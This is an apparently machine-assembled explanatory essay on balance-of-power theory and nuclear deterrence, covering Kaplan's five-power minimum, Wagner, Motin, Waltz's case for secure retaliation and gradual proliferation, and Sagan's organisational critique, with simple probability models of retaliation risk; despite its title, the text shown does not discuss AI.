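# Mutual deterrence as a substitute for many balancing powers, from nuclear weapons to AI

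## Why would a stable balance of power need many powers?

In international relations, a balance of power is a condition in which states, by arming or forming alliances, keep any one of them from dominating the rest. No world government protects a state under attack, but the state can build up its own forces or ally with others that share its interests. Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, quote an old legal definition, a "just equilibrium" that stops any state from growing strong enough to impose its will on the others, and complain that the phrase mixes description with prescription. The distinction matters because a state can help produce an equilibrium while pursuing only its own advantage.

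Great powers are the few states so strong that every other state has to reckon with them. A system's polarity is the number of great powers in it. A system with one is unipolar, with two bipolar, with three tripolar, and with more multipolar. Many theorists of balancing have held that a stable system needs several great powers, commonly at least five, although Kenneth Waltz, the most influential dissenter, preferred two. Nuclear weapons raised the possibility that a state able to strike back after any attack might hardly need partners. Judging that idea requires knowing what partners contribute to a balance of power.

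### How coalitions balance

When one or two states grow strong enough to threaten another, the threatened state finds partners among the states that expect to be next. If together they match or exceed the attackers' strength, the attack fails or never comes. This can happen even if no state cares about the balance itself. In the Thirty Years' War, for example, Catholic France paid Protestant Sweden to fight the Catholic Habsburgs because France feared the Habsburgs as neighbours.

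The number of powers matters for three reasons. A threatened state needs someone to ally with, and it needs a replacement if a partner makes a separate peace or takes a bribe. The partners together must also outweigh the strongest state, which may be far stronger than any of them alone.

Suppose all states are equally strong, allies' strengths add up, the stronger side wins, and equal sides deadlock.

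If there are only three equally strong states, and A and B attack C, they outweigh it two to one. No other state can help C, so it can survive only by persuading one of its attackers to stop. It can warn them that once it is gone, they will face each other alone. If A takes 60 per cent of the spoils, B will then be the weaker of the two (1.4 against 1.6), with no possible ally. But B is no safer if it refuses to join the attack, because A can make the same offer to C, and the two can attack B instead. Being the target is the worst position, so each state has a reason to form a pair before the other two do.

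A fourth state, D, can come to C's aid and make it two against two. But C then depends entirely on D, which can demand a lot in return for its help, or stay neutral and leave C alone against two. A fifth state, E, gives C another possible ally.

| Equal states | Bystanders when two attack one | Attackers against defenders if every bystander helps | The same if one bystander stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
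| 3 | 0 | 2 to 1 | no bystander |
| 4 | 1 | 2 to 2 | 2 to 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 3 |

If states are equally strong, five is the smallest number at which a state attacked by two others can lose one potential partner and still hold the attackers to a deadlock. Having more states also helps against a single dominant one. If one state is twice as strong as each of the others, then in a system of three the other two can only match it, and only if they act together. In a system of five, any three of the other four outweigh it.

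Even five powers are not safe, because three can gang up on the other two, leaving no bystander. The two are still better placed than C was when it faced two opponents alone, and they would gain the majority if they persuaded any one of the three to change sides. Adding powers also creates a problem that this arithmetic leaves out, because the more bystanders there are, the easier it is for each to leave the fighting to others.

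Not every great power is available as a partner, either. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor from 1871 to 1890, recalled in his memoirs that he wanted a treaty with at least one great power to limit the range of possible coalitions against Germany. The archive German History in Documents and Images (GHDI) reproduces the passage. He thought the British constitution ruled out alliances of assured permanence, and that Italy alone was too weak to offset the other three powers. That left Austria or Russia. The teaching page *'Dropping the pilot' (Punch Magazine, 1890)* attributes to him the saying that, among five players, one should always be on the side of the three. With France hostile and Britain aloof, the only majority Germany could form was with Austria and Russia, who were at odds with each other.

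### Kaplan's rules and the minimum of five

The best-known attempt to turn this reasoning into a theory came from the American political scientist Morton Kaplan. His book *System and Process in International Politics* (1957) set out six models of an international system. The one he called the "balance of power" system has no world authority and a small group of "essential actors", roughly the great powers, whose behaviour follows six rules. In paraphrase:

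1. Increase your capabilities, but negotiate rather than fight.
2. Fight rather than pass up a chance to increase your capabilities.
3. Stop fighting rather than eliminate an essential actor.
4. Oppose any state or coalition that tends towards predominance over the rest.
5. Constrain any state that subscribes to a supranational principle of organisation.
6. Let defeated essential actors back in as acceptable partners, or promote a lesser state to take the vacant place.

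The rules seem to conflict, since they require a state to be greedy and then to hold back. The future need for allies connects them. Kaplan (1961), in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics*, described a statesman who must choose between limiting his gains to keep his future allies and grabbing as much as he can now. Today's enemy may be the partner a state needs in ten years, so a state that destroys its enemy leaves itself and every other state with fewer possible partners. If the winners in a system of five eliminate two states, they are left with a system of three, where one state is always in danger of facing an alliance of the other two.

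The rules also need a minimum number of states because the stability of Kaplan's model depends on short-term alliances that shift with interest, and alliances can shift only if there are enough states to choose among. He set the minimum at five essential actors. He also argued that when a system has only a handful of states, individual decisions do not average out as they do in a market with thousands of firms, so a single decision may be decisive and the loss of one important state can upset the whole system. Anything that stops alliances from shifting also threatens stability. Kaplan wondered, for instance, whether a revolutionary ideology could spread far enough to paralyse the states that would normally combine against its leader.

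The figure of five is less firm than its frequent repetition suggests. Kaplan called it a "regularity" of his model, meaning that the number and the rules go together, and he admitted in 1961 that no game model yet existed from which his conclusions followed. Finding the best strategy by computer had proved too complex. He had designed a table-stakes game with Arthur Lee Burns and Richard Quandt in which human players would look for the best strategy instead, but nobody had yet used it systematically. History was not much help either, because there have been few balance-of-power systems and they differ in many ways at once. He also saw a danger that people could fudge the theory to fit almost any facts.

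The economist Kenneth Boulding raised a different objection in his 1958 review of the book, *Theoretical systems and political realities*. He took six or seven states as the typical number for the model and objected that Kaplan never explained how states come to accept the rules, or what makes an actor "essential". He remarked that Poland in the eighteenth century clearly did not qualify; Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it up among themselves between 1772 and 1795. The objection is serious because Rule 3 protects only essential actors, and a state learns whether it is one when its neighbours decide whether to stop fighting before they eliminate it.

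### Are three powers really so dangerous?

Later work with better mathematics did not confirm the minimum number of powers. Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986) modelled the system as a noncooperative game, in which no outside authority enforces the players' agreements. In this model, systems with any number of actors from two to five could be stable, and three-actor systems were the most stable in one well-defined sense.

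In a three-state system, a state can survive an attack by the other two because neither attacker can let the other grow too strong. A state that acquires more than half of all resources can beat everybody else combined. Suppose A and B attack C, and C sends its forces against B while letting A seize territory unopposed. A soon approaches half the total, so B has to switch sides and help C stop it. Wagner conceded that how much C has left at the end depends on somewhat artificial assumptions about how fast A absorbs resources and how long the others take to redirect theirs. More generally, he argued that victims keep their independence partly because allies cannot stop one another from profiting when they divide the victim's resources. Binding agreements might therefore make the system less stable, since C could not turn A and B against each other if they could commit themselves to an equal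 split.

Motin (2024), however, concluded in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that tripolarity is more warlike than either bipolarity or multipolarity. He examined three tripolar systems: the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and China again in the sixth century. The two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, as balancing theory would predict, but when one power abruptly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race to prey on it. Three cases cannot establish a law, but they suggest that C's rescue depends on C staying strong enough to be worth rescuing.

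Part of the disagreement is about the word "stability", which can mean that the great powers do not fight one another, that none of them is eliminated, or that their number does not change. A system can be stable in one of these senses but not in another. The Seven Years' War of 1756–63 was fought among Europe's five leading states, and all five survived it. By about 1900 the United States had joined the great powers, which changed their number, although none had disappeared and no war among them had caused the change. A great power could also disappear without changing the number if a lesser state rose to take its place, as Kaplan's sixth rule allows.

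Kaplan's system is stable in that its membership lasts. It need not be peaceful, since his second rule is that states should fight for gains. Wagner's results concern survival. Only some distributions of power also produce peace in his model, and the more stable of those are unequal. Motin's first claim is about war. Three powers could fight one another constantly and all survive, so Wagner and Motin could both be right about the same system. But two Chinese cases are still evidence against Wagner's model, because the rival states did not survive. The Three Kingdoms ended in 280 with the Jin dynasty ruling all of China, and the sixth-century contest ended the same way under the Sui in 589.

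### An order that does not rest on coalitions

All of this assumes that the stronger side wins and is better off for winning. Arthur Lee Burns (1957), in *From Balance to Deterrence*, pointed out that new weapons can shift the balance towards whoever is best at making or using them, and can also change how states conduct their relations.

Kaplan modeled the extreme case as a "unit veto" system, in which every actor, however small, has weapons that let it destroy any other before being destroyed itself. A coalition of four then gains little over a single state, because the single state can still destroy each of the four. Boulding thought the model was plainly inspired by the prospect of even the smallest nations having hydrogen bombs. He wrote that no such system had ever existed among states, but that the Colt revolver, the "equalizer", had apparently produced something like it among people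 in the Wild West. He could match Kaplan's other systems to kinds of market, from competition to monopoly, but for the unit veto he saw "no economic analogue, thank heaven", except perhaps a market where any firm could take all of another's customers with the slightest price cut. His own, bleaker guess was that separate states might cease to be viable as the cost of delivering destruction over long distances fell, and that possibly only a world state would be viable.

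The revolver comparison also shows an ambiguity in the phrase "before being destroyed itself". A gun makes a small man the equal of a large one, but if whoever draws first kills the other before he can fire, both have a reason to draw first. If a dying man can always fire back, neither has much reason to start. The phrase covers both situations, which nuclear strategists developed terms to distinguish.

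Deterrence means dissuading an attacker by threatening punishment, while defence dissuades by making the attack fail. The coalitions described so far work mainly by defence, because they outweigh the attacker. A first strike opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is the victim's reply with whatever weapons have survived. A counterforce strike aims at the other side's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, and it is a disarming strike if it removes the ability to retaliate. A second-strike force, also called secure or assured retaliation, consists of weapons that can survive an attack and then inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. Suppose a state has 400 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them, leaving twenty. If the attacker would not accept losing twenty cities for anything it could win, the force was secure enough. Somebody must also be able to order the weapons'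 use after the attack. Command and control means the people, sensors and communications through which a state makes that decision and carries it out.

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two sides can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Without MAD, each side is again tempted to attack first, either preventively, before its rival grows strong, or pre-emptively, when the rival's own attack seems imminent. A gunman pre-empts when he draws because he thinks he sees the other man's hand move.

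The difference between defence and deterrence reopens the question of how many powers a stable balance needs. A weak state needs partners to defeat a stronger attacker, and extra partners in case some fail it. But it can threaten to punish an attacker with only weapons that survive and the will to use them, and being many times stronger may not make the attacker any safer. Can retaliation therefore substitute for having many powers, and for which of the three kinds of stability?

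## Why would secure retaliation make a small number of powers enough?

Suppose A and B attack C again, two to one, but C now has a second-strike force. C's army still loses, but C can then destroy cities in both A and B, and their larger armies cannot prevent it. If A and B know this beforehand, and neither would accept losing those cities, C is safe even if D and E don't help defend it.

Retaliation also changes how many weapons a state needs. Conventional strength is relative, since whether an army of 300,000 is large depends on the army it has to fight. Waltz argued in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that nuclear weapons are absolute. Once a state has a second-strike force, more weapons make it no safer and no more threatening to its rivals. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Waltz took the explanation from the strategist Bernard Brodie: a weapon that never has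 to fight others of its kind does not become obsolete when a better one appears. A missile only has to survive the other side's missiles, but battleships fight each other, so the British battleship *Dreadnought* made older ones obsolete in 1906.

Secure retaliation also makes mistakes about the enemy's strength matter less. Waltz pointed out that in 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory even though they believed their forces were quite evenly matched. Between such armies, a small error can turn an expected win into a defeat. A state facing nuclear retaliation can badly misjudge the damage it would suffer and still make the same decision, because losing either two cities or ten is ample reason not to attack.

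### An attacker's arithmetic

A small model shows how wide the margin is. Let G be what the attacker gains from a successful attack, L what it loses if any retaliation arrives, and q the chance that some does. If waiting costs nothing, the attack pays only if

G > q × L

With G = 1 and L = 100, q has to be below 1 per cent.

If the defender has 20 hidden warheads and a first strike destroys each with probability k, independently of the others, the strike destroys all 20 with probability k^20. The chance of retaliation is therefore q = 1 − k^20. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each warhead still faces a 64 per cent chance of retaliation. At 99 per cent, the risk is 18 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, the attacker needs a k of about 0.9995, or no more than one miss per 2,000 warheads.

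| Hidden warheads | q if k = 0.90 | q if k = 0.95 | q if k = 0.99 | k needed for q below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% | above 0.99 |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% | about 0.998 |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% | about 0.999 |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 18% | about 0.9995 |
| 100 | over 99% | 99% | 63% | about 0.9999 |

At k = 0.95, an attacker that counts ten warheads when there are twenty expects a 40 per cent risk that at least one will survive, when the real risk is 64 per cent, but either risk should be enough to deter it. Real military promises have fallen well short of the level required in the last column. In 1962, according to Waltz, the US Tactical Air Command promised that a strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba would certainly destroy 90 per cent of them, but would not guarantee destroying the rest.

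The victim might also decide not to fire. Once deterrence has failed, destroying the enemy's cities gains it nothing and may provoke a second attack. Waltz replied that the attacker would have to risk its own cities on the victim's restraint: "Uncertainty of response, not certainty, is required for deterrence". The model supports this. If k is 0.95, attacking is worthwhile only if the attacker puts the chance that the victim orders a reply below about 1.6 per cent.

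The 64 per cent figure assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. Twenty warheads on twenty trucks that choose their own hiding places may come close to this, but twenty warheads aboard one submarine are a single target. If the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking the submarine, the risk of retaliation is only 5 per cent. Relying on a single command post creates the same problem. If no crew can fire without an order, and the attacker has a 99.5 per cent chance of cutting off every order, the risk of retaliation is at most 0.5 per cent, whether the state has 20 warheads or 2,000. An attacker may also know when its chances are unusually good. If it breaks a code that reveals every hiding place, it can strike that week, however safe the warheads were on average.

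Concealment matters as much. Suppose the attacker knows where all 20 warheads are, and each of the attacker's own warheads has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. Aiming four at each target raises k to 0.9999 and cuts q to 0.2 per cent, but it takes 80 warheads, so the relative size of the two arsenals matters in this case. Extra warheads help much less against a target the attacker cannot find. Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons are absolute therefore holds only while enough of them are hidden or can otherwise survive an attack.

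### Why allied arsenals do not add up

In Kaplan's system a middling state could tip the balance by taking its army over to the other side. Waltz argued that lesser states could not use nuclear weapons to tip the strategic balance between the United States and the Soviet Union in this way, because "nuclear forces do not add up". The quality of warheads, delivery vehicles, surveillance and command and control matters more than the size of the force, so combining several national forces helps little. To match the superpowers' technology, the states of western Europe would have had to collaborate fully, which had proved politically impossible. They also could not share the decision to fire, because one ally's use of the weapons might be fatal to all of them. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, often said that nuclear weapons made alliances obsolete, and Waltz thought he was right at the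 strategic level.

A simpler reason, in the model, is that a secure force is already enough to deter an attack. If an ally adds another 20 warheads to C's 20, an attacker's risk of retaliation rises from 64 to 87 per cent at k = 0.95, but a 1 per cent risk would already have deterred it. Adding a second attacker also makes little difference. If A and B attack together and C keeps ten warheads for each, each attacker still faces a 40 per cent risk. The second attacker matters only if it brings weapons or sensors that raise k.

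However, the weak forces of several allies can add up to a deterrent even if they are not combined into one great power's force. Suppose two allies with eight warheads each face an attacker whose k is 0.999. Either ally alone poses a 0.8 per cent risk of retaliation, which is too little to deter the attacker. Together they pose a 1.6 per cent risk, which is enough, provided that each would really fire on the other's behalf. Waltz wrote that the Soviet Union had to worry about French, British and Chinese forces as well as American ones, and that these worries strengthened deterrence.

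This lets C survive and keeps it at peace with any state that would have fought it only for conquest. The number of great powers can still change, because a state's rank depends on its economy and political cohesion as well as its weapons. The Soviet Union, for example, still had a huge arsenal that nobody had attacked when it broke up in 1991.

### Bipolarity and nuclear weapons as separate causes of peace

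Waltz's second argument for a small number of powers does not depend on retaliation. He argued that in a bipolar system, the two great powers are so much stronger than any other state that each relies mainly on its own resources. He called this internal balancing, as opposed to external balancing, in which a state looks for allies. In 1978, for example, the Soviet Union accounted for over 90 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending and the United States for about 60 per cent of NATO's. West Germany, the second-largest contributor to NATO, accounted for 11.5 per cent.

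A power that does not need its allies can restrain them. In 1914 Germany followed Austria-Hungary into war because its ally's defeat would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, at no risk to its own security. When there are only two powers, each also knows who its main enemy is. With five, each may hope that another will deal with an aggressor, and the aggressor may hope that the others will not unite. Waltz admitted that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but he thought this the lesser evil, since overreaction at worst wastes money and perhaps causes limited wars, while miscalculation among several powers can lead to a general war.

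Waltz changed his mind about how much of the peace to credit to bipolarity and how much to nuclear weapons. His 1964 case for bipolarity already rested partly on the superpowers' second-strike forces, according to Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984). In his main theoretical work, *Theory of International Politics* (1979), nuclear weapons took up only a handful of pages and were a secondary cause of peace, according to an essay published by E-International Relations. Two years later he presented them as the second of two forces for peace, alongside bipolarity. By 1988 he found it difficult to believe that bipolarity alone accounted for the peace between the superpowers, and he wrote that nuclear weapons had "banished war from the center of international politics". In his theory, polarity belongs to the structure of the system, while weapons belong to individual states, which he called units.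 He later called the arrival of nuclear weapons the greatest unit-level change in modern history, and perhaps in all history.

Waltz's arguments about bipolarity and nuclear weapons both imply that a state can do without allies, but only the nuclear argument implies that the number of powers matters less. The bipolarity argument still depends heavily on the number, since it holds that two great powers are better than five because each of the two is enormous. That would not help a state of ordinary size. Secure retaliation could protect such a state, and in the model it would protect each of five equal powers as well as it would each of two. The Cold War had both bipolarity and secure retaliation, so its long peace cannot by itself show which was responsible.

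### The case for more powers

In the same year as Waltz's first defence of bipolarity, Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* that war should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards many. Their first reason was that two powers oppose each other on every issue, whereas among five an opponent on one issue may be an ally on the next, which makes implacable hatred less likely.

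Their second reason was that a state with more rivals can give less attention to each. If each state divides its attention equally, it gives 100 per cent to its only rival in a system of two, but 25 per cent to each of its four rivals in a system of five. Deutsch and Singer supposed that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it will move towards armed conflict. If that share were a third, no pair among the five would reach it. Divided attention should also slow arms races, because a state that watches four rivals reacts less sharply to each.

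Waltz answered that less attentive states make more mistakes. Both effects seem plausible. But states do not divide their attention equally. In 1914, the European powers focused mostly on the opposing alliance.

Wayman suggested that the two sides were talking about different kinds of bipolarity. Power can be concentrated in two states, which he called power bipolarity, or states can split into two hostile camps, which he called cluster bipolarity. The Allies and the Axis in the Second World War were two such camps, each containing several great powers. Using data on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, he found that wars were smaller when power was more concentrated, as Waltz's argument implies. In the twentieth century there was also more war when alliances formed two camps, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but this pattern did not seem to hold in the nineteenth. These are correlations,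 and the data cover only two decades of superpower rivalry. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons for nearly all of that time, so the data cannot show whether bipolarity or nuclear weapons kept them from fighting.

Deutsch and Singer's case for many powers leaves out the development that Waltz thought decisive. A footnote in their article excludes the effects of radical changes in weapons, including an increase in weapons of mass destruction to very high levels. Some who accepted nuclear deterrence still thought the number of powers mattered. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) contrasted traditional theory, which preferred many powers, with arms-control theory, which generally held that a nuclear balance between two powers was more stable than one among several.

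### How hard is a secure force to build?

Waltz thought secure forces were easy to build because warheads are small, light and easy to move. A lesser power could deploy ten real warheads and ten dummies and let its rivals suspect that it had more. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, had earlier argued nearly the opposite. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), he attacked the common belief that two sides with nuclear weapons automatically deter each other.

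One commentator wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be insane. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would probably never leave the ground. Even if they were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could survive anything except being inside the bomb crater, he put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million. In the model, the damage from retaliation would then have to be a million times as large as the gain the attacker hoped for. Wohlstetter's ten bombers don't deter as Waltz's ten hidden warheads do, because the bombers sit at known bases and the attacker has a thousand missiles available for each.

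Surviving the attack is only one of six things a retaliatory force has to do. It also has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, receive an order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. A solution to one problem can worsen another. Polaris missile submarines were hard to find, but an attacker might jam their long-distance communications or destroy the centres that sent them orders. A missile light enough to move around might carry too few decoys to get past the enemy's defences. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that good shelters would raise the number of weapons needed to about 60.

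Buying more bombers would not help much, because the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other's spending, favoured the attacker. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and a missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it on the ground if it had no other protection. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the attacker's advantage at ten to one or better. He concluded that many states might own nuclear weapons but few could deter the Soviet Union with them. America's European allies had less money and were also closer to the Soviets, who could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power on nearby bases as at intercontinental range.

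Wohlstetter was writing about a force that consisted mostly of bombers, and he thought the United States could build a secure one if it worked at it. By 1981 Waltz could point out that even if a Soviet strike destroyed America's land-based missiles, thousands of warheads would remain at sea and thousands of bombs in the air. Waltz thought uncertainty helped the defender, because no attacker could be sure of complete success, but Wohlstetter warned against confusing the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. If American planners do not know how accurate Soviet missiles are, that does not deter Soviet planners who do know. In the model, q is always the attacker's estimate.

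He also challenged the assumption that waiting carries no risk. A Soviet leadership that faced defeat in a peripheral war, a revolt spreading from its satellites, or an American attack might find it riskier not to strike. If p is the chance that the rival will strike first, and that strike would also cause a loss of L, attacking is the better choice whenever q is below p + G/L. With p at 20 per cent, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to 21 per cent, and a k of 0.99 becomes high enough to justify an attack. Waltz called it silly to think that the Soviet Union would attack the United States because of a revolt at home, since he could not see how a nuclear strike would save the regime. He did not dismiss the idea that the Soviets might strike because they believed the Americans were about to, but he argued that no country would push a desperate nuclear rival that far. His argument makes deterrence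 depend on the restraint of both sides as well as on their weapons.

### Wars below the nuclear level

Even a perfectly secure force does not deter everything. In *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror* (1965), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described what is now called the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can start a smaller war more safely. Stability at the nuclear level may therefore make smaller wars more likely.

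Secure retaliation may fail to deter an attack for a small prize. Suppose the prize is a border district worth only 0.1, while L, the attacker's loss from nuclear retaliation, is still 100. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below one in a thousand. The chance may be that low, because a state that retaliates over a border district invites its own destruction.

Waltz accepted much of this, writing that states can act more boldly at the periphery than at the centre. The United States could fight for years in South-East Asia, he argued, because neither victory nor defeat there would have changed the balance between the superpowers. In central Europe, where far more was at stake, East and West had not even skirmished along their border. If the chance of retaliation rises with the stakes, only small wars remain possible. This is less reassuring for a state that could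 lose its territory one district at a time, with no single district worth a nuclear war.

Where nuclear threats are not credible, states must rely on armies and allies, so the relative strength of coalitions matters in disputes over smaller stakes, as it did before nuclear weapons. How much it matters depends on how confident leaders are that a small war will stay small. Wohlstetter thought that every local skirmish between great powers raised the danger of a general war. A leader who agreed would be slower to start a skirmish, but only because the nuclear peace would seem less secure than Snyder assumed in his paradox.

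### Protecting allies

States without a second-strike force have to rely on an ally's. Extended deterrence, the threat to retaliate for an attack on an ally, is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on oneself. Once Soviet weapons could reach American cities, the United States would have risked those cities by retaliating for an attack on West Germany. Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the British opposition, said that the desire for a British nuclear force came largely from doubts about whether Americans would take that risk.

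Waltz thought Europeans worried too much. In his view, the United States cared more about western Europe than the Soviet Union did and "might well retaliate", which was enough. The model again supports this. If the attacker leaves the protector's weapons intact, then with G = 1 and L = 100 even a 1 per cent chance that the protector will use them makes the attack unprofitable. An ally may reasonably want a higher chance than that, because it suffers if the attacker miscalculates. Waltz also set two conditions: the attacker must see that the protector regards the ally as vital, and the danger must come from outside, since a nuclear threat is little use against factions within the ally's borders.

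Wohlstetter wanted the West to expand its conventional forces so that it could meet limited attacks. But the United States had planned since the early 1960s to fight in Europe with conventional weapons for as long as possible, and Waltz argued that this made war more likely because the Soviets could conclude that they might attack without suffering nuclear retaliation. Conventional forces that close Snyder's gap may therefore weaken the nuclear threat that protects the allies.

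If nuclear guarantees hold, two or three powers can protect many others, which then depend on them. If the guarantees do not hold, an unprotected state needs either the kind of coalition it would have needed before 1945 or nuclear weapons of its own. Doubts about the American guarantee led Britain to keep its nuclear force and were France's strongest reason to build one. Both remained in the alliance because they were still weak in conventional arms and needed American protection.

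## Are more nuclear states better, as Waltz argued, or worse, as Sagan replied?

If a secure nuclear force can protect a state without allies, other insecure states might be better off with one too. Waltz drew that conclusion in his 1981 paper, subtitled "More May Be Better". He ended it by claiming that "the measured spread of nuclear weapons is more to be welcomed than feared". In later versions he changed "measured" to "gradual".

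Waltz thought a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would be better than no spread, and better than a rapid one because states need time to learn what the weapons allow them to do. He wanted the United States to judge case by case, sometimes pressing a country to stop and sometimes quietly giving way, but he did not want it to hand out the weapons. In 1981 he counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and imagined that there would someday be ten, twelve or eighteen.

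Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, as Waltz expected. In 1963 President Kennedy speculated that fifteen to twenty countries might be able to deploy them by 1975. In *Waltz Responds*, a late exchange with his main critic, Waltz counted nine nuclear states. The number had briefly reached ten, when some of the Soviet Union's successors inherited its weapons. He attributed the slow pace to most countries feeling safe enough without nuclear weapons, and gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty little credit.

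Waltz did not think that more nuclear states would mean more great powers. A great power needs the resources to build every kind of military strength, and he thought becoming one had grown harder as the great powers became fewer and bigger. The United States produced about a quarter of the world's goods in 1981 and the Soviet Union about half as much. Japan's economy was catching up with the Soviet one, but Japan could not compete militarily. By his reasoning, a Pakistani or Israeli bomb would leave the world bipolar.

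Waltz answered fears that new nuclear states would be less careful than the old ones by arguing that even rulers whom Westerners considered irrational had backed down when their own power was at risk. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya kept a 1977 border conflict with Egypt from escalating. More than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and Waltz could not see why any Egyptian government would risk those cities to destroy Israel. He also thought weak states' threats were easier to believe than strong states' threats, since a state that can lose everything in a few days of conventional war may well use whatever weapons it has. But he limited this claim to the defense of territory that clearly belongs to the state, since nobody would expect Israel to commit national suicide over land it had occupied.

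### Other optimists and their conditions

The argument for more nuclear states is older than Waltz. Woods (2002), in *Reflections on nuclear optimism*, traced it to the French strategist Pierre Gallois, who argued in the early nuclear age that no state would risk annihilation for an ally, so each needed its own weapons. Gallois still wanted a "double-check" system that would let the United States block misuse of these weapons. In the 1970s R. Robert Sandoval compared a country with nuclear defences to a porcupine, which threatens none of its neighbours but is too prickly to swallow.

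In *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) used a formal model to study how the number of nuclear states affects the chance that a conflict between two states turns nuclear. They assumed that a conflict may turn nuclear if only one side has the weapons, but is unlikely to if both do, because each fears retaliation. As more states acquire nuclear weapons, the chance therefore rises at first, then falls to zero when every state has them.

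Counting pairs shows why. Suppose there are ten states, any two of which might fight.

| States with nuclear weapons | Pairs in which only one side has them | Pairs in which both do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 7 | 21 | 21 |
| 9 | 9 | 36 |
| 10 | 0 | 45 |

If the only dangerous pairs of states are those in which one has nuclear weapons and the other does not, the danger is greatest when half of all states have them. Only nine of nearly two hundred states do, so each new nuclear state increases the number of such pairs. Most of these pairs have nothing to fight about, however, so Bueno de Mesquita and Riker favoured spreading nuclear weapons only to states that lack them and face a nuclear-armed adversary.

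The risk falls to zero only if two nuclear states are perfectly safe from each other. Ten nuclear states form 45 pairs, compared with nine lopsided pairs when only one of the ten has the bomb. So if each nuclear pair carries more than a fifth of the risk of a lopsided one, the world is more dangerous when all ten have the bomb than when only one does.

Other scholars saw benefits in the spread of nuclear weapons to particular countries or regions. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist and Waltz's leading critic, listed several of these scholars in *More Will Be Worse*, his half of a book he and Waltz wrote as a debate. John Mearsheimer, an American realist like Waltz, called nuclear weapons "a superb deterrent" and thought the world would be safer if Germany, Ukraine and Japan had them. Stephen Van Evera recommended a German arsenal to deter Russia. Martin van Creveld and Shai Feldman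 expected the spread of nuclear weapons to stabilise the conflict between Israel and the Arab states.

Nearly all these proposals came with a condition, such as that nuclear weapons spread slowly, that they go only to selected states, or that the United States have a veto. Woods took these conditions as a sign that the optimists shared a low opinion of human nature, an assumption Waltz's theory was supposed to do without. The conditions may just be prudent, but they do mean that few of the optimists believed every additional nuclear state would make the world safer.

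### The organisations that look after the weapons

Waltz mostly considered what a nuclear-armed state has reason to do, while Sagan asked whether the people who handle its weapons would do it. Sagan first made the case for doubt in a 1994 article, using theories of how large organisations behave.

An organisation cannot weigh every option, so it relies on routines and often takes the first solution that seems good enough. Its members can fixate on narrow targets and forget what the targets were for. Its parts also compete. Production and sales departments quarrel in most firms, and in armed forces the services compete for money while units in the field disagree with headquarters about what they want. A navy that protects its ships from budget cuts may be acting sensibly in its own interest and still weaken the country's deterrent.

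Waltz could reply that his argument never needed leaders to be very rational, only averse to running catastrophic risks. In his general theory of international politics, states that do badly "fall by the wayside" and others imitate the successful ones, much as competition disciplines firms. Sagan accepted the comparison but pointed out that a nuclear state falls by the wayside by using its nuclear weapons. Markets work partly because an economy can tolerate a steady supply of bankruptcies, but nobody would want states to learn nuclear management through the use of nuclear weapons.

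Sagan took most of his evidence from the United States, because its records are the most open and because its highly professional armed forces and strong civilian control should make it a hard case for his theory. He expected the problems he found there to be worse in countries where the army governs, or where a weak civilian government fears a coup and promotes officers for loyalty over competence.

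He then examined three requirements of stable deterrence:

1. No state starts a preventive war while its rival is still building a nuclear force.
2. Both sides build forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate.
3. Nobody uses the weapons by accident or without authority.

Waltz's own list in 1981 differed slightly. He treated preventive war as a separate danger, and he added that a force's survival must not depend on firing early, in response to what may be a false alarm. This requirement matters because some ways of making a force survive also make an accident more likely.

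### Attacking a rival before it is ready

Waltz divided a nuclear programme into two stages. In the first, the country clearly has no bomb, so an attacker can strike without fearing nuclear retaliation. But unless the attack destroys the country's whole potential to build a bomb, the programme can restart, and the attacker must then strike repeatedly or occupy the country. In the second stage, the country may already have a few warheads. Egypt, for instance, could not know whether Israel had none, ten or twenty, and a bomb may work without a test, as the one dropped on Hiroshima did. Waltz found preventive strikes on a state at this stage "hard to imagine".

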